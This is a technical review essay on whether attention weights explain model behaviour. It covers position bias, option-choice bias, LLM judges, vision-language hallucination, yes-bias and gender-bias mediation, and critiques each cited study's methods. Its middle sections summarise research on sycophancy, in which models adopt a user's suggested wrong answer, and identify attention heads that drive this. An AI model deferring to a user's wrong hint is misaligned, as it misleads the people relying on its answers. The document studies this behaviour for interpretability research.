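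These findings are compatible with the theories that attribute position bias to model design. Causal masking and the residual stream may favor early and late tokens, while training determines how much of that advantage shows up in the answers. The models that repeated whole lists almost perfectly show that causal masking doesn't prevent accurate recall from the middle, at least for short lists. Mistral-7B's improvement after training on facts at any position suggests the same is true of longer texts.

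If this is right, the same U-shape in attention could have different consequences in two models with different training, so a researcher would have to measure accuracy by position in each.

### More attention to function words, no overall benefit

When Dangal and Shakya raised attention to articles, prepositions and punctuation, none of their four models showed a net gain. They had suspected that these tokens pass information along a sentence, so more attention to them would help models use earlier text.

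In OPT-1.3B, results improved by up to 2.8 percentage points at short distances and worsened by up to 1.5 points at longer ones. The largest loss was 5.0 points, in the 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

The result is weaker than it looks. Dangal and Shakya repeated the test with ten random seeds in GPT-2 and five in OPT, but only two in each Llama model. They reported the rise in attention for only two of the models, OPT and the smaller Llama, and checked it only at a short distance.

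The test also differs from calibration in where it adds attention. Hsieh and colleagues moved attention towards passages that probably contained the answer, while Dangal and Shakya raised it for common words whether or not they carried useful information. The results are consistent if extra attention helps only when the attended tokens carry relevant information.

Another experiment by Dangal and Shakya fits this reading. Adding commas between clauses weakened GPT-2's prediction of a later word much less than adding random words did. They argue that a new comma can collect information from the words before it, whereas extra attention to an existing comma only draws more on the information that comma already holds. However, they also put the random words in random places, so position could explain part of the difference.

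### Whether attention predicted recall of distant facts

In a further test, Dangal and Shakya gave models four similar sentences about people with invented names, then a cue that called for one of the names. A model succeeded if it ranked the right name above the other three, which would happen about 25% of the time by chance. The table compares success with how far average attention had fallen from its level at five tokens.

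| Distance in tokens | Fall in attention, Llama 1B | Fall in attention, OPT-1.3B | Success, Llama 1B | Success, OPT-1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44.9% | 38.2% | 35.5% | 36.0% |
| 50 | 85.4% | 78.8% | 44.0% | 67.0% |
| 80 | 89.7% | 81.7% | 58.5% | 84.0% |

In Dangal and Shakya's figures, attention fell faster in the Llama model than in OPT, so the curves correctly predicted OPT's advantage at 80 tokens, though the paper describes that advantage as the opposite of what they would predict. GPT-2 had the steepest fall of the three and succeeded only 10% of the time at that distance. With only three models that also differ in size and training, this match could easily be a coincidence, but it isn't evidence against attention as a predictor.

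The curves failed to predict how success would change within each model. Both Llama and OPT did better at longer distances, although attention to any one token was much lower there. But the distance test also changed the spacing between the four facts, which may have made the names easier to tell apart, so it can't show whether the fall in attention limits recall.

### The message with the most attention

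The scrambled text mentioned earlier, from *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models*, shows a clearer mismatch between attention and behaviour. The researchers gave Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, 50 tasks that required a tool they had deliberately broken. After repeated failures, they inserted a message into the conversation and recorded whether the model gave up. They also measured how much the model's last 50 generated tokens attended to the message in a single layer.

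| Inserted message | Attention to the message | Gave up |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 8% |
| Technical notice | 0.250 | 8% |
| Technical message in the first person | 0.295 | 12% |
| Reassuring message in the first person | 0.427 | 36% |
| Reassuring system notice | 0.466 | 14% |
| Reassuring first-person message, words scrambled | 0.548 | 8% |

The reassuring first-person message told the model that the failure wasn't its fault and that it could stop. Scrambling the message's words raised attention by more than a quarter but removed the effect. Both versions used the same words, so neither vocabulary nor length explains the difference.

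The model's tasks help explain the mismatch. In the tests with Wikipedia passages, it had to find and repeat an answer, so attention to the right passage gave it useful information. A scrambled message can attract attention without giving the model a usable instruction to stop. But the researchers didn't change the attention weights, so the experiment doesn't show whether the coherent message would have worked as well with less attention.

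## Order of answer options

A model that picks from a list may favour an option because of its place in the list or a hint in the prompt. The small models that Bhetwal and colleagues tested, for example, strongly preferred the first name listed. In some open models, attention in a few specific heads controlled the choice. But attention averaged over many heads was sometimes highest on the correct option when the model picked another.

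### More attention to a suggested answer

Sun and Kok (2024), in *Investigating the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Prompts*, asked models questions with two possible answers, A and B, and added remarks such as "I think the answer is (B)". This remark lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy on financial questions from 74.6% to 51.9%, but lowered GPT-4's accuracy on sports questions by less than a percentage point.

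To explain such errors, they examined attention in an example where the right answer was A but the remark led the model to answer B. They averaged the last layer's attention weights from the last token of the prompt over heads, then added up the weights on every "A" and every "B" in the prompt.

| Model | Prompt | Attention to "A" | Attention to "B" | Ratio of B to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | Without the remark | 0.0066 | 0.0112 | 1.71 |
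| Vicuna-7B | With the remark | 0.0044 | 0.0202 | 4.63 |
| Mistral-7B | Without the remark | 0.0016 | 0.0007 | 0.44 |
| Mistral-7B | With the remark | 0.0011 | 0.0231 | 20.30 |

Sun and Kok write that the increase "shows that the LLM is favoring the incorrect answer". However, their total for "B" includes the "B" in the remark itself. In Vicuna, that total rose by 0.009, so an attention weight of 0.009 on the new "B" would explain the whole rise without any change in attention to the original option. They could have checked this by measuring each "B" separately, or by adding a sentence that mentions B without recommending it.

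In the prompt without the remark, Vicuna also gave "B" 1.71 times as much attention as "A" but chose A.

Another problem is that Sun and Kok measured attention at the last token of the prompt. The prompts told the models to reason step by step before answering, so that token comes well before the choice. Sun and Kok also tracked attention while the model wrote its response, and found that attention to "B" was especially high near the end. But a model about to write "(B)" may attend to that letter regardless of what led it to the answer.

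Averaging attention over heads hides which heads changed, and only a few heads may affect the answer. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) found that only one to four of the 32 heads in a layer noticeably raised or lowered the logit of any answer letter.

Attention to an option's letter also differs from attention to its text. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) studied Chinchilla, a large DeepMind model, and identified heads that attend to the text of the correct answer and others that use this information to select its letter. Sun and Kok measured only attention to the letters.

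The experiment didn't change any attention weights, so it can't show that attention to "B" caused the wrong answer. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) draws a more cautious conclusion from a similar pattern. It reports that certain heads attended more to a user's disagreement just before the model gave its second answer, but treats this mainly as a "diagnostic correlation".

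### Changing attention to the options

In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) intervened directly on attention. They gave models from four open families factual questions with four options, preceded by either a neutral sentence or a passage arguing for a wrong option. They then looked for heads that could restore the right answer when the passage had led the model to a wrong one.

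In Llama 3, one head in a middle layer had by far the largest effect. When Sun and colleagues replaced its output with the output it produced on the neutral prompt, the probability of the right option rose by 47 percentage points on average. Replacing only its attention weights, with the value vectors unchanged, raised the probability by 42 points, so most of the head's effect came from where it attended.

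The head works by copying, so its output depends on which option it attends to, and later layers turn that output into an answer. Sun and colleagues also altered the keys in such heads to draw attention to each option in turn, which made the models choose whichever option was targeted more often. Random changes of the same kind had almost no effect.

So attention to an option can be good evidence about the model's choice, at least in these heads and on this kind of question. But Sun and colleagues found the heads by testing their effect on the answer, and could not have identified them from an attention map alone.

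Even when a head copies the chosen option, the bias may begin elsewhere. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested a hint almost identical to Sun and Kok's in three models with seven to nine billion parameters, using questions that each model answered correctly without the hint and wrongly with it.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers copied the output of one head at a time from the run without the hint into the run with it. This moved the answer back towards the right one for heads in both early and late layers. To separate heads that carry the hint from heads that retrieve an answer, they also swapped the labels of two options without giving a hint, so that the right answer might change from D to B, for example.

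The late heads mattered in both tests, with effects that correlated at 0.85, and they seem to retrieve whichever answer the model gives. A group of earlier heads mattered only when the prompt contained a hint. Removing a few of these earlier heads eliminated most of the agreement with wrong hints but barely reduced accuracy on ordinary questions. In the other two models, the hint's effect was spread over more heads.

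Chen and colleagues changed the heads' outputs rather than their attention weights. Still, their results suggest that high attention to option B in a late head may result from a preference that earlier heads introduced. Sun and Kok looked only at the last layer, so they couldn't have told whether attention there caused the preference or resulted from it.

### Attention to the right image but the wrong choice

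Attention can also favour an option that the model doesn't choose. Xian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Logit-Attention Divergence*, gave models a caption and several numbered images, and asked for the number of the matching image. With eight images, LLaVA-OneVision-8B, an open model, chose position 7 in 48.96% of cases and was about 99% accurate when the matching image was there. It never chose position 4, even when the matching image was in that position.

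Xian and colleagues measured how much attention the last token of the prompt gave to each image. They illustrate the result with an average over five examples in which the correct image was fourth. Attention peaked at the fourth image, but the model gave the highest score to the third.

Five examples are too few to establish a general pattern, but Xian and colleagues also tested the full set of 1,000 captions, with the images for each in five random orders. They compared the model's accuracy with the accuracy of always picking the image that received the most attention, averaged over heads in the two layers that attended most to the images. In the harder tests, the wrong images looked similar to the right one.

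| Images | Model's own answer | Most attended image | Most attended image, corrected for position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, chosen at random | 67.5% | 91.1% | 96.1% |
| 8, chosen at random | 31.6% | 80.8% | 91.2% |
| 4, similar | 49.6% | 42.4% | 64.4% |
| 8, similar | 24.9% | 32.8% | 48.5% |

With random images, attention indicated the right image much more reliably than the model's answer did, so it was a poor predictor of that answer. With eight random images, the right image received the most attention in four fifths of cases, but the model chose it less than a third of the time.

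With four similar images, raw attention was less accurate than the model's answer. Attention has its own position bias, which Xian and colleagues attribute to attention sinks at the first and last positions. When the images are hard to tell apart, this bias can outweigh the difference in attention between them. Correcting for the bias raised accuracy by 22 points.

Xian and colleagues conclude that the model finds the right image, but that a preference for certain positions overrides this information when the model answers. For comparison, they ran the model on the same images in shifted orders, so that each image appeared once in every position, and averaged its scores for each image. This simpler method, which does not use attention, reached 92.9% accuracy with eight random images. The result suggests that the output contains a good deal of information about the right image, which the position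 preference hides in any single run.

### Using attention to correct the answer

Averaging over shifted orders requires one run for each position. Xian and colleagues developed a correction that needs only one run per question, after a short calibration with five examples. For the calibration, they shift the images so that the correct one appears in each position in turn, and record P(j | i), the average probability of choosing position j when the correct image is in position i.

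This probability reflects both the preference for certain positions and the match between image and caption. To separate them, the method assumes that a match multiplies the probability of the right position by a constant γ:

P(j | i) ∝ bias(j | i) × γ if j = i

P(j | i) ∝ bias(j | i) otherwise

The method sets γ to the largest ratio in the calibration data between the probability of the right position and that of a wrong one. It then divides by γ where j = i, which leaves the bias. The bias can vary with the location of the right image, because the model's preferences changed with that location.

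For a new question, the method divides the attention each image receives by the average attention to that position during calibration. After sharpening the differences, this gives πₖ, an estimate of the probability that the right image is in position k. The last step uses these estimates to calculate the expected bias and remove it from the output:

expected bias(j) = Σₖ πₖ bias(j | k)

corrected score(j) = P(j) / expected bias(j)

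Here is an invented example with two images. During calibration, the model gives position 1 a probability of 0.9 when the correct image is there and 0.7 when it is in position 2. The largest ratio is 0.9 / 0.1, so γ is 9.

| Right image | Bias towards position 1 | Bias towards position 2 |
|---|---|---|
| In position 1 | 0.9 / 9 = 0.1 | 0.1 |
| In position 2 | 0.7 | 0.3 / 9 = 0.033 |

For a new question, the model gives position 1 a probability of 0.72 and position 2 a probability of 0.28. If the estimate from attention is a 90% chance that the right image is in position 2, the expected biases are 0.64 and 0.04. Dividing the model's probabilities by these biases and rescaling gives position 2 a probability of 86%. If the estimate from attention is instead a 90% chance of position 1, the same calculation gives position 1 a probability of 60%. The model's output is identical in both cases,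 so attention determines which image the method selects.

The correction raised the accuracy of all three models that Xian and colleagues tested, which have three to eight billion parameters. Accuracy rose from 52–69% to 95–99% with four random images, and from 38–61% to 66–77% with four similar images.

Most of the gain came from attention itself. In LLaVA-OneVision, picking the image that received the most attention after correcting for position gave 96.1% accuracy with four random images, and the full method gave 98.7%. This is strong evidence that attention contained information about the right image. But Xian and colleagues didn't change the attention weights inside the model, so they didn't test whether the model's answers depended on those weights.

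The benefit also varied by task. In a test of spotting forged images, corrected attention alone was right 86.0% of the time, compared with 35.0% for the model's own answers. In a task from another benchmark, matching text to images, the figures were 24.6% and 24.3%. Attention can help find the right option only if the model has distinguished it from the others.

*Listening to the Wise Few* (2024) applies a related idea to multiple-choice questions in text. It determines the model's answer from how well queries match the keys at the end of each option, using selected attention heads instead of an average over all heads.

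### Heads behind position bias in judges

Developers often use language models to judge which of two answers is better, but some models favour an answer because of its position. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) looked for the causes of this bias in 41 open models. Removing a small set of attention heads reduced position bias by 33% to 54%, while removing random heads reduced it by about 3%. Removing heads chosen on one benchmark also reduced the bias on others by 51%.

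The selected heads therefore cause part of the bias, but about half to two thirds of it remained without them. The experiment doesn't test their attention weights separately, so it doesn't show whether these heads gave more attention to the favoured answer.

Mukherjee and Sitaram also tested direct logit attribution, a common shortcut for finding important components. It measures a component's direct effect on the logits of the two verdicts, as in the earlier example of a head with two tokens.

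The shortcut agreed only weakly with the effects of removing components. The correlation was 0.31 overall and below 0.5 for 95% of the judges. Attribution was highest around layer 30, but removal had its largest effect around layer 18.

The main reason is that 82% of the biased effect was indirect, meaning it passed through later components before reaching the verdict. Direct attribution misses such effects, as it would miss much of the role of the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small. In the judges, feed-forward layers carried more of the indirect effect than attention heads.

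Mukherjee and Sitaram's result shows that even a measure that includes the values can identify the wrong components. It doesn't show how well an attention map would have identified the heads behind the bias, because they didn't compare attention weights with the effects of removal.

### Information a judge contains and information it uses

Mukherjee and Sitaram distinguish between information that researchers can decode from a model, information that influences its verdict, and information that the model used to reach that verdict.

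LLMBar is a benchmark in which the answer that looks better is often worse. On it, 50 judges agreed with human labels only 45.6% of the time, even with results averaged over both orders of the answers. A probe, a small classifier trained on the judges' internal vectors, agreed 84.6% of the time.

Much of this could reflect length, since always choosing the shorter answer would have been right 79.9% of the time. With the influence of length and eight other surface features removed, the probe still reached 68.6%, versus 50.7% for one trained on shuffled labels. The judges' vectors therefore contain some information about which answer is better. But a probe might also detect which language the answers are in, even if the verdict doesn't depend on the language.

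To test where the vector at the point of decision influences the verdict, Mukherjee and Sitaram replaced it, one layer at a time, with the vector from a run with the two answers swapped. The replacement typically began to change the verdict 58% of the way through the model, but they could not read the verdict directly from the vectors until about 91% of the way through. These depths are approximate because the tests used only ten depths and 8 to 12 pairs of prompts per judge.

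Copying the vector shows that something in it influences the verdict, but the vector also contains information about order, length and much else, so the test can't show that the judge relied on the information the probe found. Mukherjee and Sitaram leave this question open. They found almost no relation between how early they could change a judge's verdict and how much the probe improved on that verdict (correlation 0.06).

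Removing a bias also didn't make the judges use the better information. When Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the part of the vectors that represented length, the judges stopped preferring longer answers, but their agreement with human labels didn't improve.

Xian and colleagues could decode from attention which image matched the caption, but not which number the model would give. Sun and colleagues showed that the attention they studied influenced the answer, since changing it in one head changed the answer. These findings are compatible because an average over all heads can reflect the search for evidence while a few heads select the option. Predicting a model's choice from attention therefore requires finding the heads that select it and checking them with the options in different orders.

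## Attention to images and false answers about them

Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, sometimes describe objects that are not in the picture, an error researchers call hallucination. A common explanation is that the model attends too little to the image and relies on language patterns instead. For example, it might add a dog to a picnic because the two words often occur together. Raising attention to the image often reduces such errors. But when researchers compared true and false answers from an open model, they found about as much image attention in both.

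### Evidence for a shortage of image attention

In most of these models, an image encoder divides the picture into patches and turns them into vectors that a language model can process like tokens. LLaVA-1.5, an open model used in most of the studies below, has 576 of these vectors per image. The vectors come after a system prompt with general instructions and before the user's question. Attention to the image is the total attention weight on these vectors.

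Bu, Yuan and Zhang (2025), in *Conscious Gaze*, analysed 2,000 captions that InstructBLIP, another open model, wrote for photographs. They found that 67% of hallucinations came after attention to the image had fallen below 20%.

They then developed a method that raises image attention at moments when the next word seems to depend on the picture. To find these moments, they compute a value for each likely next word y from its logit ℓ with and without each input:

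I(y) = ℓ(image and text) − ℓ(image only) − ℓ(text only) + ℓ(neither)

A word has a high value if the image and text together support it more than expected from their separate effects. When the values differ widely between candidate words, the method increases the attention scores of the image vectors in the middle layers.

With this method, the share of InstructBLIP's captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 29.1% to 26.0%. The share of all mentioned objects that were absent fell from 15.2% to 9.8%. The method also raised LLaVA-1.5's F1 score from 79.5 to 86.2 out of 100 on POPE, a set of yes/no questions about whether an object is in a picture.

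The 67% figure is hard to interpret without the corresponding figure for true statements. If two thirds of the true statements also came after the drop, low attention would not help distinguish false statements from true ones.

Caption length is a likely confound. The image's share of attention tends to shrink as the caption grows, because there are more tokens to attend to. Errors also become more common in longer captions. When Bu and colleagues let InstructBLIP write up to 512 tokens instead of 64, the share of mentioned objects that were absent from the image rose from 15.2% to 28.5%. Comparing true and false statements at the same point in a caption would help to separate the effect of caption length from any link between low image attention and errors.

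Another of their results fits poorly with the explanation that hallucinations come from a shortage of attention to the image. When the method intervened, hallucinations were three times as common as at other times, yet attention to the image averaged 67%. However, that average may include attention that the method itself added.

### Total attention in true and false answers

*Dismantling Pathological Shortcuts* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared image attention in 1,000 faithful and 1,000 hallucinated outputs from LLaVA-1.5. The researchers averaged attention over all heads and layers, both at the latest token and over the last 32 text tokens. Hallucinated outputs did not have significantly less image attention by either measure, and the two distributions largely overlapped. The paper doesn't give a test statistic, so it is unclear how small a difference the comparison could have detected.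 Averaging over a thousand heads could also hide low image attention in a few of them.

Attention to the system prompt seemed to separate hallucinated outputs from faithful ones better, with an AUROC of 0.82. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated output scores higher than a randomly chosen faithful one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

But Yu and colleagues weighted each head by how well it separated the same 2,000 outputs they used to calculate the AUROC. With this procedure, the AUROC would be about 0.84 even if LLaVA-1.5's 1,024 heads were independent and contained no information. The actual heads are correlated, which makes the inflation smaller, but only a test on new outputs could show how much of the 0.82 is due to this inflation.

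In *When Looking Is Not Enough*, Cao, Zou and colleagues (2026) asked LLaVA-1.5 whether a cricket bat was under the batter's body. It wasn't, but the model answered "yes" with a probability of 0.58. The model's attention to the image was high in the middle layers, where "yes" overtook "no", and peaked in the layer that produced the answer.

They also examined a larger set of false answers and read off what the model would have answered at each layer. At the layer with the most image attention, the model favoured the right answer 7.7% of the time, compared with 43% at the layer where attention varied most smoothly across the image. Because the set contains only false answers, any layer that agrees with the final output must be wrong. The comparison therefore shows that high image attention can accompany errors, but not whether true answers have more image attention than false ones.

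To measure smoothness, Cao and colleagues compare each patch with its four neighbours:

difference = sum of the neighbours' weights − 4 × the patch's own weight

A patch with a weight of 0.05 whose neighbours each have 0.01 has a difference of −0.16, while a patch with the same weight as its neighbours has a difference of 0. Doubling all the weights doubles every difference, so the measure depends on the amount of image attention as well as its pattern.

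### Sharp attention and correct answers

Even if the amount of attention doesn't matter, a model might be more reliable when it focuses on the right part of the picture. In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) tested whether sharp attention predicts correct answers in LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL, which have three to seven billion parameters. They rescaled the attention weights on the image patches to sum to 1, which removes differences in total attention. They calculated the entropy of these weights and counted how many separate regions of the image received the most attention.

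Across 3,090 items, correctness had a correlation of 0.001 with the number of regions and −0.012 with entropy. With that many items, a correlation stronger than about 0.05 in either direction is unlikely.

The items included questions about objects, counting and spatial relations, so opposite patterns in different types of question could have cancelled out. For example, scattered attention may suggest a wrong answer when the question is about a chair but be normal when it is about the weather. Such cancelling isn't the whole explanation, though, because sharpness did no better on the POPE questions alone, which are all about whether an object is present. The table gives the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones on those questions.

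| Predictor | LLaVA-1.5 | PaliGemma | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness of attention | 0.503 | 0.505 | 0.501 |
| Model's confidence in its answer | 0.541 | 0.554 | 0.532 |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.782 | 0.808 | 0.793 |
| Classifier trained on one layer's hidden state | 0.956 | 0.738 | 0.971 |

Mann and colleagues trained a classifier on LLaVA-1.5's attention to every image patch in all 32 layers, and it predicted whether answers were correct with an AUROC of 0.725. Attention therefore contained information about correctness that simple measures of its sharpness did not capture.

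The attention classifier may understate what attention contains, because it had 18,432 inputs, all averages over heads, and only about a thousand questions for both training and testing. The hidden state's advantage also depends on the layer. A classifier that used only the hidden state from LLaVA-1.5's last layer scored 0.620, below the attention classifier.

In another test, Mann and colleagues masked the 30% of image patches that received the most attention. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points in LLaVA-1.5 and 11.3 in PaliGemma. They conclude that attention is necessary for extracting information from the image, even though its sharpness doesn't predict whether the answer will be right. They don't report the effect of masking random patches, so some of the loss may come from hiding that much of the image, regardless of which patches were masked.

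A model can need the image patches it attends to even when its attention doesn't predict whether its answer is right. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about whether a dog is wearing a collar, attends closely to the dog every time and gets 80 right. If masking the dog reduces this to 60, the model needed those patches. But its attention was just as sharp when it was wrong as when it was right, so sharpness doesn't predict which answers are right. PaliGemma made an error of this kind when it attended closely to a dog with a collar but said it had none.

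### Moving attention away from the system prompt

Some vision-language models answer "yes" to most questions regardless of the image, a tendency researchers call yes-bias. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (Chan, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) studies it with pairs of prompts that differ slightly in the image or the question, so that the correct answer is "yes" to one and "no" to the other. A model that always says "yes" gets half the answers right but never both in a pair. On Winoground, where the captions in a pair use the same words in a different order, LLaVA-1.5 said "yes" 95% of the time and got both answers right for only 7.4% of pairs.

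PAI, a published method for increasing attention to the image, left the rate of "yes" answers on Winoground at 95%. If too little attention to the image caused the bias toward "yes", PAI should have lowered that rate.

Chan and colleagues propose that the system prompt, which includes the attention sink at the first token, takes attention away from both the image and the question. To test this, they moved attention between the three parts of the prompt in the last eight of LLaVA-1.5's 32 layers. In the main version, they set the attention on the system prompt to zero and divided it between the other two parts in proportion to what each already had:

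new weight = old weight + system weight × old weight / (image weight + text weight)

"Text" here means the user's question. The weights in the next table are invented as an example, but the last two columns give actual results on HallusionBench, a set of 951 questions about charts, optical illusions and other images. The correct answer is "yes" for 42% of the questions.

| Change | System | Image | Text | "Yes" answers | Accuracy |
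|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 89.8% | 45.6% |
| Remove system attention | 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 89.3% | 45.7% |
| Divide it in proportion | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 59.6% | 53.3% |
| Move it all to the image | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 65.8% | 51.5% |
| Move it all to the text | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 39.1% | 58.0% |
| Move text attention to the image | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | 83.4% | 47.2% |

Moving system attention to the text helped most, which contradicts the idea that only the image lacks attention. Chan and colleagues conclude that both the image and the question receive too little attention.

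Removing system attention may have done so little by itself for a simpler reason, which is that attention sinks usually contribute little to a head's output. In the example, plain removal and proportional division both leave the image and text in a two-to-one ratio. The only difference is that proportional division makes their combined contribution 3.3 times as large. If so, the benefit comes from amplifying what the heads take from the image and the question rather than from removing the system prompt's influence.

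The question's tokens may also supply information about the image. They come after it in the prompt, so earlier layers can already have copied visual information into them. This would help explain why accuracy on HallusionBench changed by only 0.2 percentage points when Chan and colleagues removed all attention to the image in the last eight layers. Low attention to the image therefore doesn't prove that a model is ignoring it.

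Another possible reason is that many of the pairs differ only in the wording of the question, so extra attention to the text could help the model tell them apart.

### More "no" answers, right or wrong

Proportional division improved accuracy on all of the six main benchmarks except MME, which includes many questions about artworks, landmarks and types of scene. The next table shows results for LLaVA-1.5 on benchmarks where half the correct answers are "yes". In POPE's adversarial version, the absent objects often occur in similar scenes, and in its random version they can be anything.

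| Benchmark | "Yes" answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Winoground | 95.4% → 75.4% | 53.4% → 57.9% |
| SugarCrepe | 92.0% → 85.7% | 57.5% → 62.8% |
| NaturalBench | 85.7% → 66.7% | 60.2% → 66.0% |
| POPE, adversarial | 57.9% → 45.5% | 82.2% → 85.1% |
| POPE, random | 49.7% → 42.0% | 90.4% → 88.7% |
| MME | 42.3% → 29.0% | 79.0% → 72.8% |

Chan and colleagues attribute the exception to the kind of task. They argue that late attention to the system prompt encourages the model to rely on a coarse overall impression, which is enough to recognise a landmark but not to notice a small difference between two captions. To support this, they found that the image and text vectors became less similar when they moved the attention. But this happened on every benchmark, including MME, so it can't explain why accuracy rose on some and fell on others.

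Another explanation, suggested by the table, is that the change made "no" more common everywhere, which helped where the model had been answering "yes" too often and hurt where it hadn't. On MME, "yes" answers fell by 13.3 per 100 questions, and 9.7 of those lost answers had been correct. On NaturalBench they fell by 19.0, of which only 6.6 had been correct.

Switching answers to "no" at random wouldn't have worked as well. On SugarCrepe, false "yes" answers fell by 5.8 per 100, while correct ones fell by only 0.6. The model may have become better at telling the prompts apart. Or the change may have lowered the logit of "yes" by a similar amount for every prompt, which would first switch the answers the model was least sure of. Subtracting a constant from that logit until "no" was as common as it was after the change would help decide between these explanations, but Chan and colleagues did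 not try this.

Two of their other results suggest that the change mainly affected the choice between "yes" and "no". On NaturalBench questions with answers A and B, accuracy rose only from 68.9% to 69.3%. When they asked whether a picture of a pizza topped with strawberries showed a normal scene, the model's answer switched from "yes" to "no", but the explanations before and after the change both described the topping as unusual.

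The results were weaker or different in other models. LLaVA-NeXT, a better-trained related model with seven billion parameters, also improved on every benchmark except MME, but moving attention to the image worked about as well as moving it to the text. In the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, moving all the system attention to either the image or the text raised accuracy on HallusionBench by about 10 points, but dividing it proportionally between them hardly changed accuracy. If the image and the text had both been getting too little attention, dividing it between them should have helped too.

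Proportional division never raised accuracy by more than 0.3 points in Qwen2-VL, which is from a different model family. Chan and colleagues take the direction of these changes as support for their account, but the gain on HallusionBench is two or three answers out of 951.

The yes-bias seems less common in newer models. Atabuzzaman and Thomas (2026), in *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models*, tested 13 models on POPE, where half the correct answers are "yes". Qwen2.5-VL said "yes" only 33% to 39% of the time, depending on the version of the test, and InternVL2.5 said it 43% to 52% of the time. A change that makes "no" more common would probably make Qwen2.5-VL less accurate.

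One team reports that LLaVA-1.5 answers "yes" 95% to 99% of the time, while Chan and colleagues found 53% on the same benchmark. A gap this large suggests that the two teams used different prompts or model versions, and that a model's rate of "yes" answers isn't fixed.

### Why a successful fix does not confirm the diagnosis

Chan and colleagues criticise earlier work for assuming that if increasing attention to the image reduces hallucinations, the model must have attended to it too little before. They point out that raising the image's share of attention also lowers the share of everything else, so the benefit could come from either change. Extra image attention could also make up for a weakness elsewhere in the model, such as poor use of the information it already takes from the picture.

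The researchers attribute the yes-bias to attention to the system prompt. Moving attention away from the prompt reduced the bias, but this doesn't show that attention to the prompt had caused it.

A fix can also work for reasons unrelated to the signal that inspired it. Cao and colleagues use their smoothness measure to choose an intermediate layer, then reduce the influence of the words that layer favours. The table shows how well the method worked on LLaVA-1.5's captions when they chose the layer in other ways. The score averages the percentage of captions that mention an object missing from the image and the percentage of mentioned objects that are missing.

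| How they chose the layer | Hallucination score |
|---|---|
| No correction | 32.7 |
| Total image attention | 30.4 |
| Always layer 20 | 29.0 |
| Entropy of image attention | 28.8 |
| Smoothness of image attention | 26.2 |

Smoothness gave the best result, which is some evidence that it is informative. But always using layer 20 gave more than half of that improvement without measuring attention. Using total image attention also reduced errors, although Cao and colleagues argue that it is a poor indicator of them.

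The method that Yu and colleagues developed shows how a fix can include a second change. They select heads that attend strongly to the system prompt and spread their attention widely over the image, then disrupt the attention of those heads in a second run of the model. When the two runs largely agree, they combine the logits as follows:

final logit = original logit + 2 × logit from the second run

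Suppose both runs put "dog" one point above "cat". The original model would pick "dog" 73% of the time when choosing between these two words. The formula combines the runs' scores into a gap of three points, which raises this to 95%. It therefore makes the model choose the highest-scoring word more often even if disrupting the heads had no effect, and this alone could reduce errors compared with ordinary random sampling.

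The share of LLaVA-1.5's captions that mentioned an object missing from the image fell from 57.6% to 46.4% with this method. Sharpening the model's word choices probably isn't the only reason, because disrupting the selected heads worked better than disrupting random ones. The method also outperformed two other methods when the models always chose the most likely word, a setting where sharpening gives no advantage. These checks suggest that the choice of heads matters, but they don't show that attention to the system prompt caused the errors.

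## Attention to group words and stereotyped answers

The words a model attends to when it reads "she" may show whether it associates nurses with women. Two studies tested this idea by changing attention weights. In most versions of GPT-2, the weights accounted for more than half of the effect that replacing "she" with "he" had on the rest of a sentence. In larger open models, lowering attention to the person a model favoured made its choices more even. But neither study checked whether models usually favour the person they attend to more.

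### Swapping "she" for "he"

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, used unfinished sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" fits the nurse, and "was screaming" fits the farmer. Grammar doesn't settle who "she" is, but a model that associates nurses with women will tend to prefer "was caring". The researchers compared the two continuations with a bias ratio:

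y = P("was screaming") / P("was caring")

A low ratio could simply mean that "was caring" is the more common phrase. They therefore replaced "she" with "he" and measured how much the ratio changed:

total effect = y(he) / y(she) − 1

If the swap makes no difference, the total effect is 0. If it doubles the ratio, the total effect is 1.

On WinoBias, a standard set of such sentences, the average total effect was 0.25 in GPT-2 small and 1.05 in the largest GPT-2 (1.6 billion parameters). These averages leave out every sentence in which the swap worked against the stereotype, and the weakest quarter of the rest. Across all 160 sentences, the averages were 0.12 and 0.66. The filter kept 87 sentences for GPT-2 small, which implies that about 44 of the 160 went against the stereotype.

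The total effect also correlated only weakly (0.17 to 0.26) with how unevenly men and women are spread across the two occupations in US labour statistics. The measure therefore probably captures more than occupational stereotypes.

### Direct and indirect effects

Vig and colleagues used causal mediation analysis, a statistical method, to find out how much of the effect passed through attention. The method divides the effect of a change into the part that passes through a chosen intermediate step, the mediator, and the part that doesn't. For example, a drug may act on a disease directly but also cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which affects the disease too.

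Here the change is the pronoun, and the mediator is the attention weights of one or more heads. Let y(he, she) be the ratio when the prompt contains "he" but the heads use the attention weights from the run with "she". Then

total effect = y(he, he) / y(she, she) − 1

direct effect = y(he, she) / y(she, she) − 1

indirect effect = y(she, he) / y(she, she) − 1

The ratios in this example are invented.

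| Pronoun in the prompt | Attention weights from the run with | Ratio | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| she | she | 0.50 | – |
| he | he | 0.65 | Total: 0.30 |
| he | she | 0.54 | Direct: 0.08 |
| she | he | 0.61 | Indirect: 0.22 |

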